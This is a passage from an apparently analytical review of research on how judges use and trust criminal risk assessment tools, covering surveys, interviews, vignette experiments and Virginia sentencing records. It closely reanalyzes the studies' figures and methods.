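These two obstacles call for different remedies. More places in local programs would help a judge who agrees with the recommendation but cannot carry it out, but not one who thinks the assessment of the child is wrong. The override figure counts both kinds of case together. It also combines judges with probation officers, and risk assessments with needs assessments, so it does not measure how often judges reject risk scores.

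### A question about artificial intelligence and bias

In January 2020 the National Judicial College, a school for judges in Reno, Nevada, asked the people on its email list one question, which was whether artificial intelligence "holds promise to remove bias from bail and sentencing decisions". It explained artificial intelligence as "using computer programs and algorithms". Judges could answer yes or no and add a comment. Fine, Le and Miller (2023) analyzed the replies in *Content Analysis of Judges’ Sentiments Toward Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment Tools*.

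Of the 381 judges who replied, 243 (64 percent) answered no. The question does not name a tool or mention accuracy, recidivism or helpfulness. It also sets a high standard, because a tool can reduce bias without removing it. A judge might answer no because she worries that arrest records reflect biased policing, or because she sees no bias in her sentences to remove. Either judge could still find the NVRA useful for identifying people unlikely to steal again.

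The comments suggest some of the reasons. Fine and colleagues divided the remarks of 168 judges into 325 statements, each expressing one idea, and classified 229 as negative, 33 as neutral and 63 as positive. The most common theme, in 84 statements, was that decisions involve qualities only a human can appreciate. Seventy-three statements expressed distrust of the data or the programming, and 61 defended judicial discretion. Thirty expressed a fear of being replaced, which seems to have little to do with an advisory points worksheet. Forty-eight statements mentioned a practical benefit, and 18 suggested that AI might help reduce bias.

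These are counts of statements, so a judge who listed three objections is counted three times. They exclude the 213 judges who left no comment. Fine and colleagues report that their two coders agreed 89 percent of the time, but that figure does not correct for agreement by chance, so the coding is less certain than it looks. Two people who each marked a theme as present in a random tenth of the statements would agree about 82 percent of the time.

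Fine and colleagues conclude that judges show algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm in place of a human even when the algorithm is more accurate. The survey can't establish that, because it didn't offer judges an algorithm known to be more accurate than they were. Some of the judges' objections are also reasonable arguments about evidence. One judge wrote that computer programs might remove human biases but would "only create new ones". That depends on the data behind the particular tool, and a judge who raises the point may be weighing the tool's merits carefully.

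The researchers acknowledge most of the survey's other limits. It reached only judges in contact with the college, those with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply, and it did not measure how familiar respondents were with AI. It also combined bail with sentencing, although bail decisions concern people who have not been convicted. According to Fine and colleagues, judges on both sides of the question thought such tools should supplement judges, not replace them, a condition that Virginia's rules already meet.

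### Federal judges and chatbots

In a more recent survey, *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) emailed a questionnaire in December 2025 to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 federal judges they had identified. They received 112 replies, a response rate of 22.3 percent. Nearly 62 percent of the respondents had used at least one of the AI tools listed in the questionnaire in their judicial work, but only 22.4 percent did so weekly or daily.

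The twelve tools on the list are six general chatbots, such as ChatGPT and Claude, and six legal products, such as the AI research service in Westlaw. None of them produces a risk score. Judges used AI mostly for legal research (30 percent) and document review (15.5 percent). Of the 110 judges who answered a question about tasks, five said AI informed their decisions and two said they used it to make decisions. The questionnaire had no questions about what kind of decisions these were, or about sentencing or recidivism.

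Judges could name other AI tools they used at work. Only four wrote anything, and none of them mentioned a risk instrument. This doesn't show that federal judges avoid risk scores, because few people would think of a form that adds up points when asked about AI. Many respondents would also have had no occasion to use risk scores in sentencing, since 31 of the 112 were bankruptcy judges, who don't sentence anyone, and six were appeals court judges, who review sentences but don't ordinarily impose them.

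Many of the judges feared that a chatbot would invent a case and that the citation would end up in a published opinion. The NVRA doesn't carry that risk because it adds up a few facts, though a clerk can enter one wrongly. A judge might reasonably ban chatbots from chambers and still consult a risk worksheet in every eligible case.

Judges' use of chatbots is easy to confuse with their use of risk scores because people call both "AI." Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026), which announces the survey, uses "AI tools" to mean chatbots and research software. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, which announces research on Virginia's sentencing records, uses "AI software" to mean the state's risk scoring. Neither study shows that most federal judges now sentence with the help of an algorithm, though someone who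 read both announcements could easily conclude that.

### The same judges, two answers

The federal survey also shows how much a change of wording can affect judges' answers. Jaitley and colleagues first listed the tools by name and asked how often judges used each one. They then listed tasks and asked which ones judges used AI for, with "I don't use AI in my work" as one of the options. Fifty-one percent chose that option, compared with 38.4 percent who had said they never used any listed tool. Fifteen judges who had reported using a tool, three of them weekly, then said they did not use AI.

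The judges gave all of these answers in a questionnaire designed to take about five minutes. They may have considered occasional use too slight to count, or may not have thought of a feature in familiar research software as AI. Surveys about risk scores can have the same problem. A judge who glances at Virginia's checkbox might say yes if asked whether she considers the recommendation, but no if asked whether she uses an algorithm.

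One judge could therefore belong to several majorities that seem to conflict. She might want risk assessment to play some part in sentencing, doubt that software can remove bias, and use an AI service to look up cases. The table lists the main questions in shortened form. It uses the recalculated percentages for colleagues' views on accuracy and includes the Virginia row for comparison.

| Who answered | What they were asked about | Question | Answer |
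|---|---|---|---|
| 90 judges, Hyatt and Chanenson | Risk assessment in general | Should it be part of sentencing in some manner? | 89 percent yes |
| 83 judges, Hyatt and Chanenson | Risk assessment in general | Which do your colleagues think is more accurate? | Human judgment 61 percent; tools 16; equal 23 |
| 92 judges, Hyatt and Chanenson | Risk assessment in general | How would it affect average sentence length? | No real change 39 percent; shorter 38; longer 23 |
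| 84 Virginia judges, Monahan and colleagues | The NVRA | Do you rely on it or on experience to judge risk? | 58 percent rely on it at least as much as on experience |
| Juvenile court professionals, Shook and Sarri | Risk, needs and security instruments | How valuable are they in making decisions? | Only somewhat; risk assessment least |
| 381 judges, Fine and colleagues | Artificial intelligence, no tool named | Does it hold promise to remove bias from bail and sentencing? | 64 percent no |
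| 112 federal judges, Jaitley and colleagues | Twelve chatbots and legal research tools | How often do you use each at work? | 62 percent use at least one, if only rarely |
| 110 of the same federal judges | AI, left undefined | Which tasks do you use it for? | 51 percent say they don't use AI |

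## What judges say in interviews

In an interview, researchers can ask judges what they mean, which they couldn't do with the fifteen judges who contradicted themselves about AI on the federal questionnaire. They can also hear about things nobody thought to put on a form. But each interview can take an hour, so researchers hold few of them, mostly with judges who volunteer. The interviews can therefore help researchers understand why a judge ignores a score, but they provide very little information about how many judges do so.

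### The Virginia judges who agreed to talk

Metz, Monahan and colleagues (2019) interviewed 24 Virginia judges for *Risk and Resources*. The interviews were semi-structured, meaning that the researcher had a list of topics but could ask follow-up questions. According to *Assessing Risk*, the interviewees were Circuit Court judges who agreed to talk further after the survey. They made up about 15 percent of the state's 161 Circuit Court judges, and they were probably more interested in the NVRA, or more annoyed by it, than the judges who did not return the postcard that came with the questionnaire.

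The researchers identified seven themes from ideas that recurred in the interviews, rather than sorting the answers into categories chosen beforehand. These themes account for differences in how judges use the NVRA. In their summary, the researchers emphasize the supply of alternative programs in the community, how prosecutors and other court actors shape sentences, and judges' willingness to reject plea agreements.

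The shortage of programs had already come up in the survey, but its fixed questions did not cover prosecutors or plea agreements. Suppose the prosecutor and Dana's lawyer agree on ten months in the county jail. A judge who accepts nearly every agreement will approve the ten months whether Dana's score is 9 or 24, while one who thinks the term too harsh for a low-risk defendant might reject it. Either judge could truthfully report on the survey that he always considers the score.

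Metz and colleagues also found that some judges knew about the instrument and embraced its benefits, while others did not know what it did or what evidence supported it. The uninformed interviewees may have been among the fifth of judges who did not say on the questionnaire that they were familiar with the NVRA. But a judge could also feel familiar with a form that arrives in every packet without knowing that its points come from a study of reconvictions. That judge might see the total as a bureaucrat's opinion, in which case it would be sensible to rely on experience instead.

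Prosecutors' views of risk also matter, because prosecutors help shape the sentence. For *Valid or Voodoo?*, Garrett, Metz and colleagues (2020) interviewed 30 Virginia prosecutors and defense lawyers. They wanted to find out why the two groups had disagreed, in an earlier survey of 70, about the role of recidivism risk in plea bargaining and sentencing hearings. Prosecutors saw the public as their client, while defense lawyers saw the defendant as theirs. Prosecutors were also more likely to believe that past behavior strongly predicts future behavior. The two groups did not divide in the same way over the validity of the NVRA. A prosecutor with no particular objection to Dana's score might therefore still refuse to offer her probation, because of her earlier conviction and the prosecutor's duty to the public.

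### An instrument that hides its score

Pennsylvania's judges get much less information from their instrument than Virginia's do. In 2010 the state legislature ordered the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing to adopt a risk assessment instrument. The Pennsylvania Statutes' *Adoption of risk assessment instrument* defines this as "an empirically based worksheet" of factors that help predict recidivism. The work took a decade, and the Commission's *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2019) was the fifth version it released for public comment.

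Pruss (2023) reports in *Ghosting the Machine* that the Commission received more than 100 public testimonies between 2017 and 2019, most of them hostile. Critics argued that the tool would reproduce racial bias, and probation officers expected it to add to their work. The Commission responded by removing the most disputed parts one at a time. An earlier version would have shown the judge the defendant's score and where it fell in the range of all scores. The final version, the Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument, shows the judge neither.

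It took effect in July 2020 and applies to people who go to trial or plead guilty without an agreed sentence, except in drunk-driving cases. The software adds points for age, gender, earlier convictions, juvenile record and type of offense. For example, someone under 21 gets 5 points for age, and someone over 49 gets none. The total ranges from 0 to 18 and falls into a low, typical or high band. On the guidelines form, the judge sees only a small text box, which reads "Additional Information" if the defendant's risk is low or high and "NA" if it is typical.

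The additional information is usually a presentence investigation report, a probation officer's account of the defendant's background. The Commission wanted judges to order these reports for the right defendants and use them to find good candidates for alternative sentences. The score can affect a sentence only if it leads a judge to order a report she would not otherwise have ordered, and the report then changes her mind. If Dana scored low and her accomplice scored high, both would get the same two-word label, and the judge could not tell from it which of them had scored low.

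### Who Pruss interviewed, and what their number can support

The abstract of *Ghosting the Machine* reports 23 interviewees, but the methods section lists 22: 15 criminal court judges, three probation officers, and four current or former members of the Commission's staff. The paper does not explain the difference, but it does not affect the findings about judges, because the demographic table also lists 15 judges.

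Pruss approached 86 judges, some recommended by judges she had already met, and interviewed 15. They came from five counties, including Philadelphia and Allegheny, the two most populous. Half of the interviews lasted 50 minutes or more. Only two of the judges said they regularly consulted the instrument, and neither could remember a case where it had affected the decision to order a report.

Two of the 15 judges Pruss interviewed, or 13 percent, said they consulted the tool regularly, but that is not a reliable estimate of the share of Pennsylvania judges who use it. Among all 86 judges she approached, the share could be anywhere from 2 percent, if none of the other 71 consulted it regularly, to 85 percent, if all of them did. The upper figure is hard to believe. Pruss thinks that judges who agree to an interview about risk assessment know more about it than most, and some of those who declined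 said it was because they were unfamiliar with the tool.

Although the sample is small, the interviews are decent evidence that most judges in these counties did not use the tool. If half of all judges regularly consulted it, a random sample of 15 would include two or fewer regular users only about once in 270 draws. The 15 judges interviewed were not chosen at random, but the most likely bias would have inflated the number of users.

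Pruss kept interviewing until she heard nothing new, which researchers call saturation. This works well for collecting reasons but does not show how common each one is. She says she supports campaigns against such technology, and she hired two consultants from an activist group, the Coalition to Abolish Death by Incarceration, to help choose her questions. A reader might suspect that she went looking for failure, but the Commission that built the instrument also found no matching change when it compared how often judges ordered reports before and after the instrument was introduced.

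### Why the judges ignored it

Most of the judges had settled habits about ordering presentence reports, and none of them wanted to change. Some ordered a report for every trial case, some only in serious cases, and others almost never. A label advising a judge to order a report gives no new information to one who always does. Nearly half of the judges also said that the reports were not much help, since in many counties they contain little that a judge can't find out by talking to the defendant. Five judges called the instrument "useless" or "worthless".

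A report can also do harm because it can take 60 days or longer to prepare, and a low-risk defendant with a minor charge may spend that time in jail. One judge refused to let a defendant "sit 8 more weeks in jail because some computer program said so". Ignoring the tool was the lenient choice in this case, but a Virginia judge who does not follow a low-risk recommendation imposes the harsher of the two available sentences.

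All but two of the judges misunderstood something about the instrument, including many who ignored it. Some believed that it displayed a risk score, or that a judge had to do something to produce the result. Several asked Pruss to show them where the recommendation appeared on the form. One did not believe that the county had such a tool and phoned the supervising judge during the interview to check.

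The Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument standards* required the Commission to run six months of training from January 2020. Commission staff told Pruss that the pandemic had derailed their information campaign. The usual courses might not have reached the judges either, since one judge was logged in to a judicial education session during her interview. Better training would have corrected the mistakes, but it would probably not have changed many decisions, because the label recommends a report that judges either order already or consider a waste of time.

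### Was it distrust of algorithms?

About half of the judges also worried that a formula leaves out the defendant's humanity, which was the most common theme in replies to the National Judicial College about AI. Some feared racial bias. Others thought a tool might help a new judge but not an experienced one.

Pruss argues that distrust was secondary and that organizational causes explain the result better: county habits about reports, the Commission's changes to the instrument, and the poor flow of information to judges. She bases this partly on the fact that judges brought up their lack of confidence later in the interview, after she had started to probe. That is weak evidence, because her interview guide left general questions about risk assessment until near the end.

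The judges who liked risk assessment are better evidence, because aversion to algorithms can't explain why a judge who is enthusiastic about one ignores another. A slight majority of the 15 judges interviewed supported risk assessment at some stage of a criminal case, and four were outspoken advocates, but only one of those four regularly consulted the Commission's instrument. Some supporters worked in counties where presentence reports include ORAS, a much more detailed assessment, which one of them preferred because it was "shinier and faster".

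More than half of the judges wanted different information from what the label gave them. They wanted to know which sentences reduce reoffending, how the Commission had calculated the risk, and whether the defendant's risk was high, moderate or low. The Commission had removed the risk level in response to its critics. Distrust of algorithms therefore contributed to the outcome in Pennsylvania, but much of that distrust came from the public. It led the Commission to remove much of the instrument's content, and the judges then found little use for what was left.

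Nine judges said, unprompted, that judges don't like being told what to do, but none of the nine included themselves. Seven described their own sentencing as better than other judges'. This is another reason to be cautious about the national survey's question on what colleagues thought of risk tools.

The instrument still appears to be in force. The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Risk Assessment* page lists it as effective since July 2020 and mentions no replacement, and the 2026 text of the Pennsylvania Statutes still requires the Commission to have one. Under the November 2024 version of the Pennsylvania Code, courts "shall use" it to identify cases that need more information. The judges interviewed were working under the same rule, so the instrument still being in force doesn't show that they have started to read the label.

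### Bail judges who quote the score when it suits them

Pennsylvania's judges never see a numerical risk score, but in many bail hearings an officer reads one aloud. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 of the 61 judges (44 percent) who handled bail hearings in four large urban courts, between July 2022 and July 2023. The study also used interviews with lawyers and court officers and 50 hours of observation in one of the courts.

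These judges decide whether people awaiting trial stay in jail, are released under conditions such as cash bail or electronic monitoring, or are released on a promise to return. The most commonly reported hearing length was five minutes. One judge, whom Esthappan calls Judge Brown, said he would normally want to know why a score was high before agreeing with it, but he found scores most useful when he had rushed into court without reading the file. How much he relied on them depended on how busy the morning was, so to answer a survey question about whether he relies on the score or on experience, he would have to average over busy and quiet mornings.

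The judge called Garcia rejected some risk scores as too high and others as too low, based on her own view of the charge. She described a 62-year-old with a tenth of a gram of crack cocaine, whose high score came from a long criminal history, and said she would not impose the strict conditions that went with the score. Months later, Esthappan watched her jail a man with a low score because the charge involved a gun with an extended magazine.

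Judges also used the scores to defend their decisions in public. Many opened the session by announcing that a statistically validated risk assessment guided their decisions. They cited a score when it supported the decision. When it didn't, they said they had reached the decision "despite" the score and added a brief remark about the case. Judge Hall admitted using the score as "a justification to do something that a victim doesn't want us to do".

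Esthappan concludes that judges invoked scores selectively to legitimate punitive sanctions. The argument for expecting judges to lean toward severity is that the news covers released defendants who hurt someone but rarely people who were jailed needlessly. Yet Judge Hall was talking about cases in which the victim wanted the defendant locked up, and Judge Garcia dismissed a high score to be lenient. The interviews are much stronger evidence that judges use scores selectively than that this selectivity mostly makes outcomes harsher. To test the second claim, a researcher would have to count decisions.

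Citing a score as a justification doesn't fit neatly under consulting, reliance, following or influence. If a judge makes up her mind and then cites a score that happens to agree, she has consulted it, and the records will show that she followed it, but it did not influence her decision. But if Judge Hall would not have dared to release the defendant without a score to cite, the score changed the outcome even though he did not need it to estimate the risk. No question in the Virginia questionnaire could have detected either practice.

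### What carries over to sentencing

A defendant at a bail hearing is legally innocent, and the judge has to predict whether he will return to court and stay out of trouble until trial. Garrett and Monahan (2020) point out in *Judging Risk* that retribution has no proper place in that decision, although it arguably does in sentencing. Sentencing judges also usually have more to read, including the guidelines worksheets, so they probably rely on a score for lack of other information less often than bail judges do, except perhaps on days with many guilty pleas.

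The fear of public blame should carry over better, since someone a judge keeps out of prison can also commit a new crime. In Virginia, a judge who wanted to give Dana probation over the store owner's objections could point to the low-risk recommendation. The NVRA provides no similar justification a judge could cite for a harsher sentence, but a judge who wanted to send Dana to prison could leave her score unmentioned.

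The written-reasons rule that most of Virginia's judges opposed would make judges give reasons, but perhaps not very informative ones. *Judging Risk* describes what happened in Kentucky after 2013, when the state's Supreme Court told judges to speed up the release of defendants with low or moderate scores and to give written reasons if they imposed cash bail instead. Some judges just wrote "flight risk" or "danger". If Virginia's judges could also comply with a word or two, the rule may have less effect than expected by the 60 percent of them who thought it would produce more alternative sentences.

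## Experiments that show judges a score

Unlike questionnaires and interviews, a vignette experiment doesn't depend on judges describing their own practice. Researchers give judges a short account of an invented case (the vignette) and ask for a sentence. Half of the judges, chosen at random, might read Dana's file with her risk score, while the other half read the same file without it. Judges aren't asked whether the score made a difference, and because each reads only one version, they can't easily tell what the researchers varied.

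Because chance decides who sees the score, the two groups should be similar in severity, experience and opinion of risk tools. The difference between their sentences then measures the score's influence:

influence = share who incarcerate with the score − share who incarcerate without it

If 60 of 100 judges send Dana to prison without seeing her score and 45 of 100 do so after seeing it, the score's influence is −15 percentage points. This is a net figure, so the score may have made 15 judges in 100 more lenient, or 25 more lenient and 10 more severe.

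### A poor defendant and an affluent one

Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020), in *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants*, used this method with 340 judges who had sentencing experience. The judges read about a man with a drug conviction and chose between probation, jail and prison. The researchers wrote the case so that either probation or incarceration would be reasonable, and adapted the materials to each judge's jurisdiction.

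Each judge read one of four versions of a file. The defendant was either a casual construction laborer who had dropped out of high school or a computer technician with a degree, and the file either included risk assessment information or left it out. The information was the same for both men and described a moderate to high risk of reoffending. Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice* quotes the paper's estimates of how likely judges were to choose jail or prison.

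| Defendant | Without risk information | With risk information | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relatively poor | 45.8 percent | 61.2 percent | +15.4 points |
| Relatively affluent | 59.5 percent | 44.4 percent | −15.1 points |
| Average of the two | 52.7 percent | 52.8 percent | almost none |

Judges were harder on the technician when they had no risk information and harder on the laborer when they did. Skeem and colleagues suggest that poverty affects a sentence in opposite ways, because a judge thinking about blame may see a deprived background as a partial excuse, while a judge thinking about future crime may see it as a sign of risk. The risk information may have shifted judges' attention from blame to future crime, so that poverty counted against the defendant.

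The risk information seems to have changed the outcome for about 15 defendants in 100 in each wealth group, but in opposite directions. A researcher who compared judges with and without the information, and ignored the defendant's wealth, would have concluded that it did nothing, as the bottom row of the table shows. Any other study of influence could miss effects in the same way.

The size of the effect is uncertain. If the four groups were equal in size, each had 85 judges, and each of the two changes has a margin of error of about 15 points, so either could be close to zero. The gap between the two changes is 30.5 points, with a margin of about 21, so chance is unlikely to explain the reversal, but the true gap could be only a third of the estimate. The researchers had tentatively predicted that wealth would matter equally with or without the risk information. They developed their explanation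 after seeing this unexpected result, so it needs to be tested in a second experiment.

Virginia's larceny form has no line for income or schooling, so a laborer and a technician of the same age and sex with the same record get the same total. The experiment suggests that judges may still treat the two differently, because a judge has to decide what the total means for each defendant. But Skeem and colleagues caution that their result may not hold for low-risk defendants, the group the NVRA identifies. The result could apply more readily to Virginia defendants who score above the cut-off, since a judge might read the empty checkbox as a warning.

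The outcomes also differ. The researchers counted any jail term as incarceration, whereas Virginia can count a short one as an alternative sentence.

### A label on a teenager's file

Jonnson and Viljoen (2020), in *What are Judges' Views of Risk Assessments*, asked judges for their opinions of risk tools and ran an experiment with them in the same online study. They invited 2,450 members of two judges' associations and kept the answers of 170. The response rate was 9.2 percent, far below the Virginia survey's. Random assignment makes the groups within an experiment comparable, but such a small set of volunteers may still not be typical of judges.

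In the questionnaire, 81 percent of the judges endorsed using risk tools at sentencing. About 56 percent said the results should get moderate emphasis in decisions about where to place an offender, and another 12 percent said substantial emphasis. Half thought a tool should count for less than clinical opinion, and 8 percent thought it should count for more.

The vignette described Steve, an adolescent who had pleaded guilty to a minor theft. In the high-risk version, he had a history of violence, school suspensions and suspected gang ties. In the low-risk version, he was committed to school, had a steady job and felt remorse. Some judges also read that an "empirically supported risk assessment tool" had rated him high or low risk. The researchers analyzed the answers of 139 judges who passed checks on whether they had read the case properly.

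The rating made little difference to where judges would send Steve. For the high-risk Steve, 56.0 percent of judges who saw the rating chose a restrictive placement, such as a group home or custody, compared with 48.8 percent of those who did not. Almost no judges chose one for the low-risk Steve, with or without the rating. Because the groups were small, the margin of error around the 7-point difference is about 25 points, and the experiment could easily have missed an effect as large as the one in the drug case.

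Judges did seem to recommend more intensive treatment programs for the high-risk Steve when they saw the rating. The published percentages work out to 24 of 25 judges with the rating and 33 of 42 without it. The evidence is weaker than Jonnson and Viljoen suggest when they present this as a real effect. Their test of whether the rating worked differently for the two versions of Steve gave a p-value of .062, just above the usual .05 threshold, and a direct comparison of the two groups of judges gives about .08. They also report that judges agreed with each other more when they saw the rating. Part of that increase follows automatically from 24 of 25 judges giving the same answer.

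About two thirds of these judges wanted tools to have at least moderate emphasis in placement decisions, yet the rating barely changed their placements. Both findings can hold because the file already described Steve's gang ties and violence, so a judge could give his risk a great deal of weight without a tool's rating. The experiment measured what the label adds to a full description, and a judge who knows the case well may learn little from it. Judges who saw no rating may also have assumed that someone had used a tool, particularly after answering a long questionnaire about such tools.

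McPhee, Heilbrun and colleagues (2023), in *What's Risk Got to Do With It*, studied how people interpret risk labels. They gave 309 juvenile court staff a case about a 15-year-old arrested for the first time, for simple assault. Each participant saw a risk category, which the researchers randomly set to low, moderate, high or very high. Most participants were probation officers, and only 15 percent were judges or magistrates.

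The participating staff estimated a higher chance of reoffending when the category was higher, and those who estimated a higher chance were more inclined to send the boy away from home. But the category itself had no simple, significant link to that decision. The staff seem to have translated the label into their own probability and acted on that. If one judge takes "high risk" to mean a 40 percent chance and another 80 percent, they can both believe the tool and still reach different decisions. Virginia's points total is open to interpretation in the same way.

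McPhee and colleagues also excluded 221 people who got basic facts about the case wrong or skipped the questions about them. Of those, 123 failed the question about the boy's risk level, which they had just read in a very short text. Some had probably stopped paying attention to the survey, but the result still suggests that a judge who is shown a score may not take it in.

### Stated trust and behavioral trust

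In *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms*, Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues (2025) compare what people say about algorithms with what they do when they receive advice from one. They ran three experiments in late 2022 with the same 1,019 people. About 42 percent were lawyers or law students, 31 percent had worked as paralegals and 29 percent in law enforcement, with some overlap. Only about 29 (2.8 percent) were judges, too few for the researchers to analyze separately.

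The experiment on recidivism used eight real defendants from Broward County, Florida. Participants read a short profile with the defendant's age, sex, charge and record, and estimated the chance of another felony within two years. They then saw a second estimate and could revise their own. The researchers varied only the stated source of the second estimate: an algorithm, a judge with more than ten years' experience, or a survey of 286 people.

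They measured behavioral trust as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

Suppose a lawyer first gives a defendant, Dana, a 60 percent chance of reoffending, then sees the algorithm's estimate of 20 percent and revises to 50. The lawyer has moved 10 of the 40 points toward the algorithm's estimate, so the weight given to its advice is 0.25. A weight of 0 means the lawyer ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the lawyer adopted it completely.

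In 79 percent of the answers, participants gave the advice less than half the weight, whatever its source. They gave the algorithm's advice about 6 percent more weight than the experienced judge's, and the judge's about 12 percent more than the survey's. On a simpler measure, the distance between the final estimate and the advice, the algorithm and the judge differed by only about one point, which could have been chance. These professionals mostly trusted their own judgment, but they did not give advice less weight because it came from an algorithm. Judges in the Virginia survey who rely mainly on experience may therefore be no more suspicious of a formula than of a colleague.

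A further experiment dealt with a search warrant. Participants were as willing to issue one after a match by facial recognition software as after an identification by an eyewitness. (The paper's introduction claims that they relied on the software more, but its results show no difference.)

The sentencing experiment concerned a man who had pleaded guilty to conspiring to transport cocaine. The guidelines suggested 5 to 15 years, and an adviser called him low risk and recommended two years. Participants stayed closest to the recommendation when it came from a probation officer or a prosecutor. One explanation the researchers offer is that a prosecutor who asks for leniency is unusually convincing. Participants followed an algorithm about as closely as they followed an experienced judge. Every participant received the recommendation, so the experiment can't measure how much difference the advice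 itself made.

Kennedy and colleagues measured stated trust by asking people to explain in their own words why they did or did not trust the advice, then using software to classify the topics and tone of the answers. They conclude that people express skepticism about algorithms but use them anyway. There is no single figure for the gap between stated trust and use, because use was measured as a number between 0 and 1 and stated trust by the tone of a comment.

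The gap may also be smaller than the conclusion implies. After the recidivism experiment, people commented slightly more positively on the algorithm than on the judge or the survey, which matches the order in which they weighted the advice. Their comments were clearly negative later, when the researchers asked about the growing use of algorithms in bail and sentencing in general. Someone can reasonably oppose that trend and still find a particular estimate helpful.

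Some participants' comments did conflict with how they used the algorithm. One wrote that algorithms "aren't super reliable for human behaviors" and then adopted the algorithm's estimates completely. Another wrote that "Algorithms are good" and gave the estimates no weight. Because these conflicts run in both directions, they are better evidence that people's comments poorly predict their behavior than that people generally understate their use of algorithms.

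### Answering before the score appears

Participants in the recidivism experiment had to give an estimate before they saw any advice, which made it possible to calculate how much each person changed their answer. But giving an estimate first may also affect the result. Someone who has just typed "60 percent" may want to defend it, or may take the invitation to revise as a hint that it was wrong. A Virginia judge doesn't have to give an estimate first. The judge may see the ticked box before forming any view of the defendant, and then read the rest of the file with it in mind.

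Most experiments on how people predict reoffending have used members of the public recruited online, and their results also depend on details of procedure. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on algorithms and judges, describes an experiment by Dressel and Farid in which lay people predicted relatively well. Those participants learned after each prediction whether it was right. People did considerably worse in similar experiments without this feedback, and sentencing judges rarely get anything like it.

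Algorithmic advice has modest effects on lay people's predictions. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, participants in an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues changed their predictions in 7 percent of cases after seeing an algorithm's prediction. Green and Chen found that people who saw an algorithm's advice predicted more accurately than those who did not, but less accurately than the algorithm alone.

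Judges might respond differently from lay participants for several reasons. Lay participants usually see a few clear facts, all of them relevant, and may earn money for accurate predictions. A judge reads police reports and victims' statements, has sentenced many people before, and has to consider punishment as well as risk. But Kennedy and colleagues compared their professionals with a national sample from an earlier experiment and found a similar pattern. The public also gave about 6 percent more weight to an algorithm than to a judge, and 72 percent gave advice less than half the weight. This similarity makes lay results a more credible guide to how lawyers and police officers respond, but the sample included too few judges to show much about them.

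### What an invented case leaves out

A judge responding to a vignette sends no one to prison and has no defendant to watch, no victim to face and no news coverage to worry about. It isn't obvious which way this biases the results. A judge with nothing to fear may follow a low-risk rating more readily than she would in court. But the bail judge who used scores to justify decisions that victims opposed would have no need to do so in an experiment, so a vignette would miss that influence.

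The judge in a vignette also chooses the sentence freely, with no plea agreement to accept or reject. Skeem and colleagues expect both wealth and risk information to matter less in a courtroom, where judges have more material and meet the people involved. Their experiment is therefore good evidence that a score can change how judges treat poor and affluent defendants, but it doesn't reliably show how large the effect is in practice.

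A field experiment avoids most of these problems by randomizing real cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the first one to test risk scores with judges, a trial covering 1,891 cases. It tested the Public Safety Assessment, a score built from nine factors, in bail decisions rather than sentencing. Judges who received the score followed its recommendation 70 percent of the time. But they were too lenient with people who went on to reoffend, and too strict with people who did not, about as often as judges without the score.

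Judges can therefore follow 70 percent of recommendations without their decisions detectably improving, perhaps because they would have made most of the recommended decisions anyway. But the trial's result concerns accuracy, and a score could change many individual decisions without changing the error rates. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from this trial and from studies of court records that risk tools have had at most modest effects on judges. They do not discuss the vignette experiments with the drug defendant or with Steve. They report that the trial's finding held for men and women and across racial groups, but mention no comparison between poor and affluent defendants.

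## How often judges follow the recommendation

Virginia's judges follow fewer than half of the low-risk recommendations they receive. In *Judging Risk*, Garrett and Monahan analyzed the Sentencing Commission's records for fiscal year 2016, when 8,443 people were eligible for the NVRA. They compared each person's result on the form with the sentence the judge imposed.

| NVRA result | Received an alternative | Did not | Total | Share who received one |
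|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 1,433 | 1,963 | 3,396 | 42.2 percent |
| Higher risk | 941 | 3,079 | 4,020 | 23.4 percent |
| No score on file | 408 | 619 | 1,027 | 39.7 percent |
| All eligible | 2,782 | 5,661 | 8,443 | 33.0 percent |

The follow rate for the low-risk recommendation is the 42.2 percent in the top row.

The article's wording can mislead a reader who skips the table. The 2018 draft correctly gives the low-risk group as 40.2 percent of all 8,443 eligible offenders. The published version gives 45.8 percent and still describes it as a share of all 8,443, but it is the share of the 7,416 people who had a score. The text also calls the low-risk group "least violent" and the higher-risk group "violent". Neither label fits, because the NVRA excludes anyone with a violent felony conviction. The 23.4 percent is the rate for drug, larceny and fraud offenders who did not score below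 the cut-off.

The draft also gives the number of completed forms as 6,787, which does not match the 7,416 scores in the table. The table's rows and columns add up, so its figures are safer to use.

### The cases without a score

People with no score on file received alternatives almost as often as people with a low-risk recommendation. This doesn't show that the form makes no difference, because the cases without a score differed from the scored cases in other ways. Prosecutors prepared the guidelines paperwork in 83 percent of them, compared with 53 percent of the scored cases, and 62 percent had a written plea agreement, compared with 39 percent. A prosecutor who has already agreed to probation has little reason to fill in a form that might recommend it. A missing form also doesn't prove that nobody considered the risk, since the lawyers may have discussed the NVRA while negotiating.

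The follow rate is somewhat uncertain because some scores are missing. If all 408 people with missing scores who received an alternative would have scored low risk and the other 619 would not, the rate would rise to 48 percent. If instead the 619 would all have scored low risk and the 408 would not, it would fall to 36 percent.

### What counts as an alternative

*Judging Risk* also lists the sanctions the 1,433 low-risk defendants received. Judges ordered supervised probation in 86 percent of cases, restitution in 35 percent, substance abuse treatment in 20 percent, and drug court in 1 percent. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because a sentence can combine several sanctions.

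In 680 cases, or 47 percent of the alternative sentences, the judge replaced a prison term with a shorter stay in a local jail. The other 753 people who received an alternative made up 22 percent of all low-risk defendants, and some of them were still confined for a time, for example in a state detention center. So although about two in five low-risk defendants received an alternative, at most about one in five received treatment or probation at home.

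### What the gap between the groups can show

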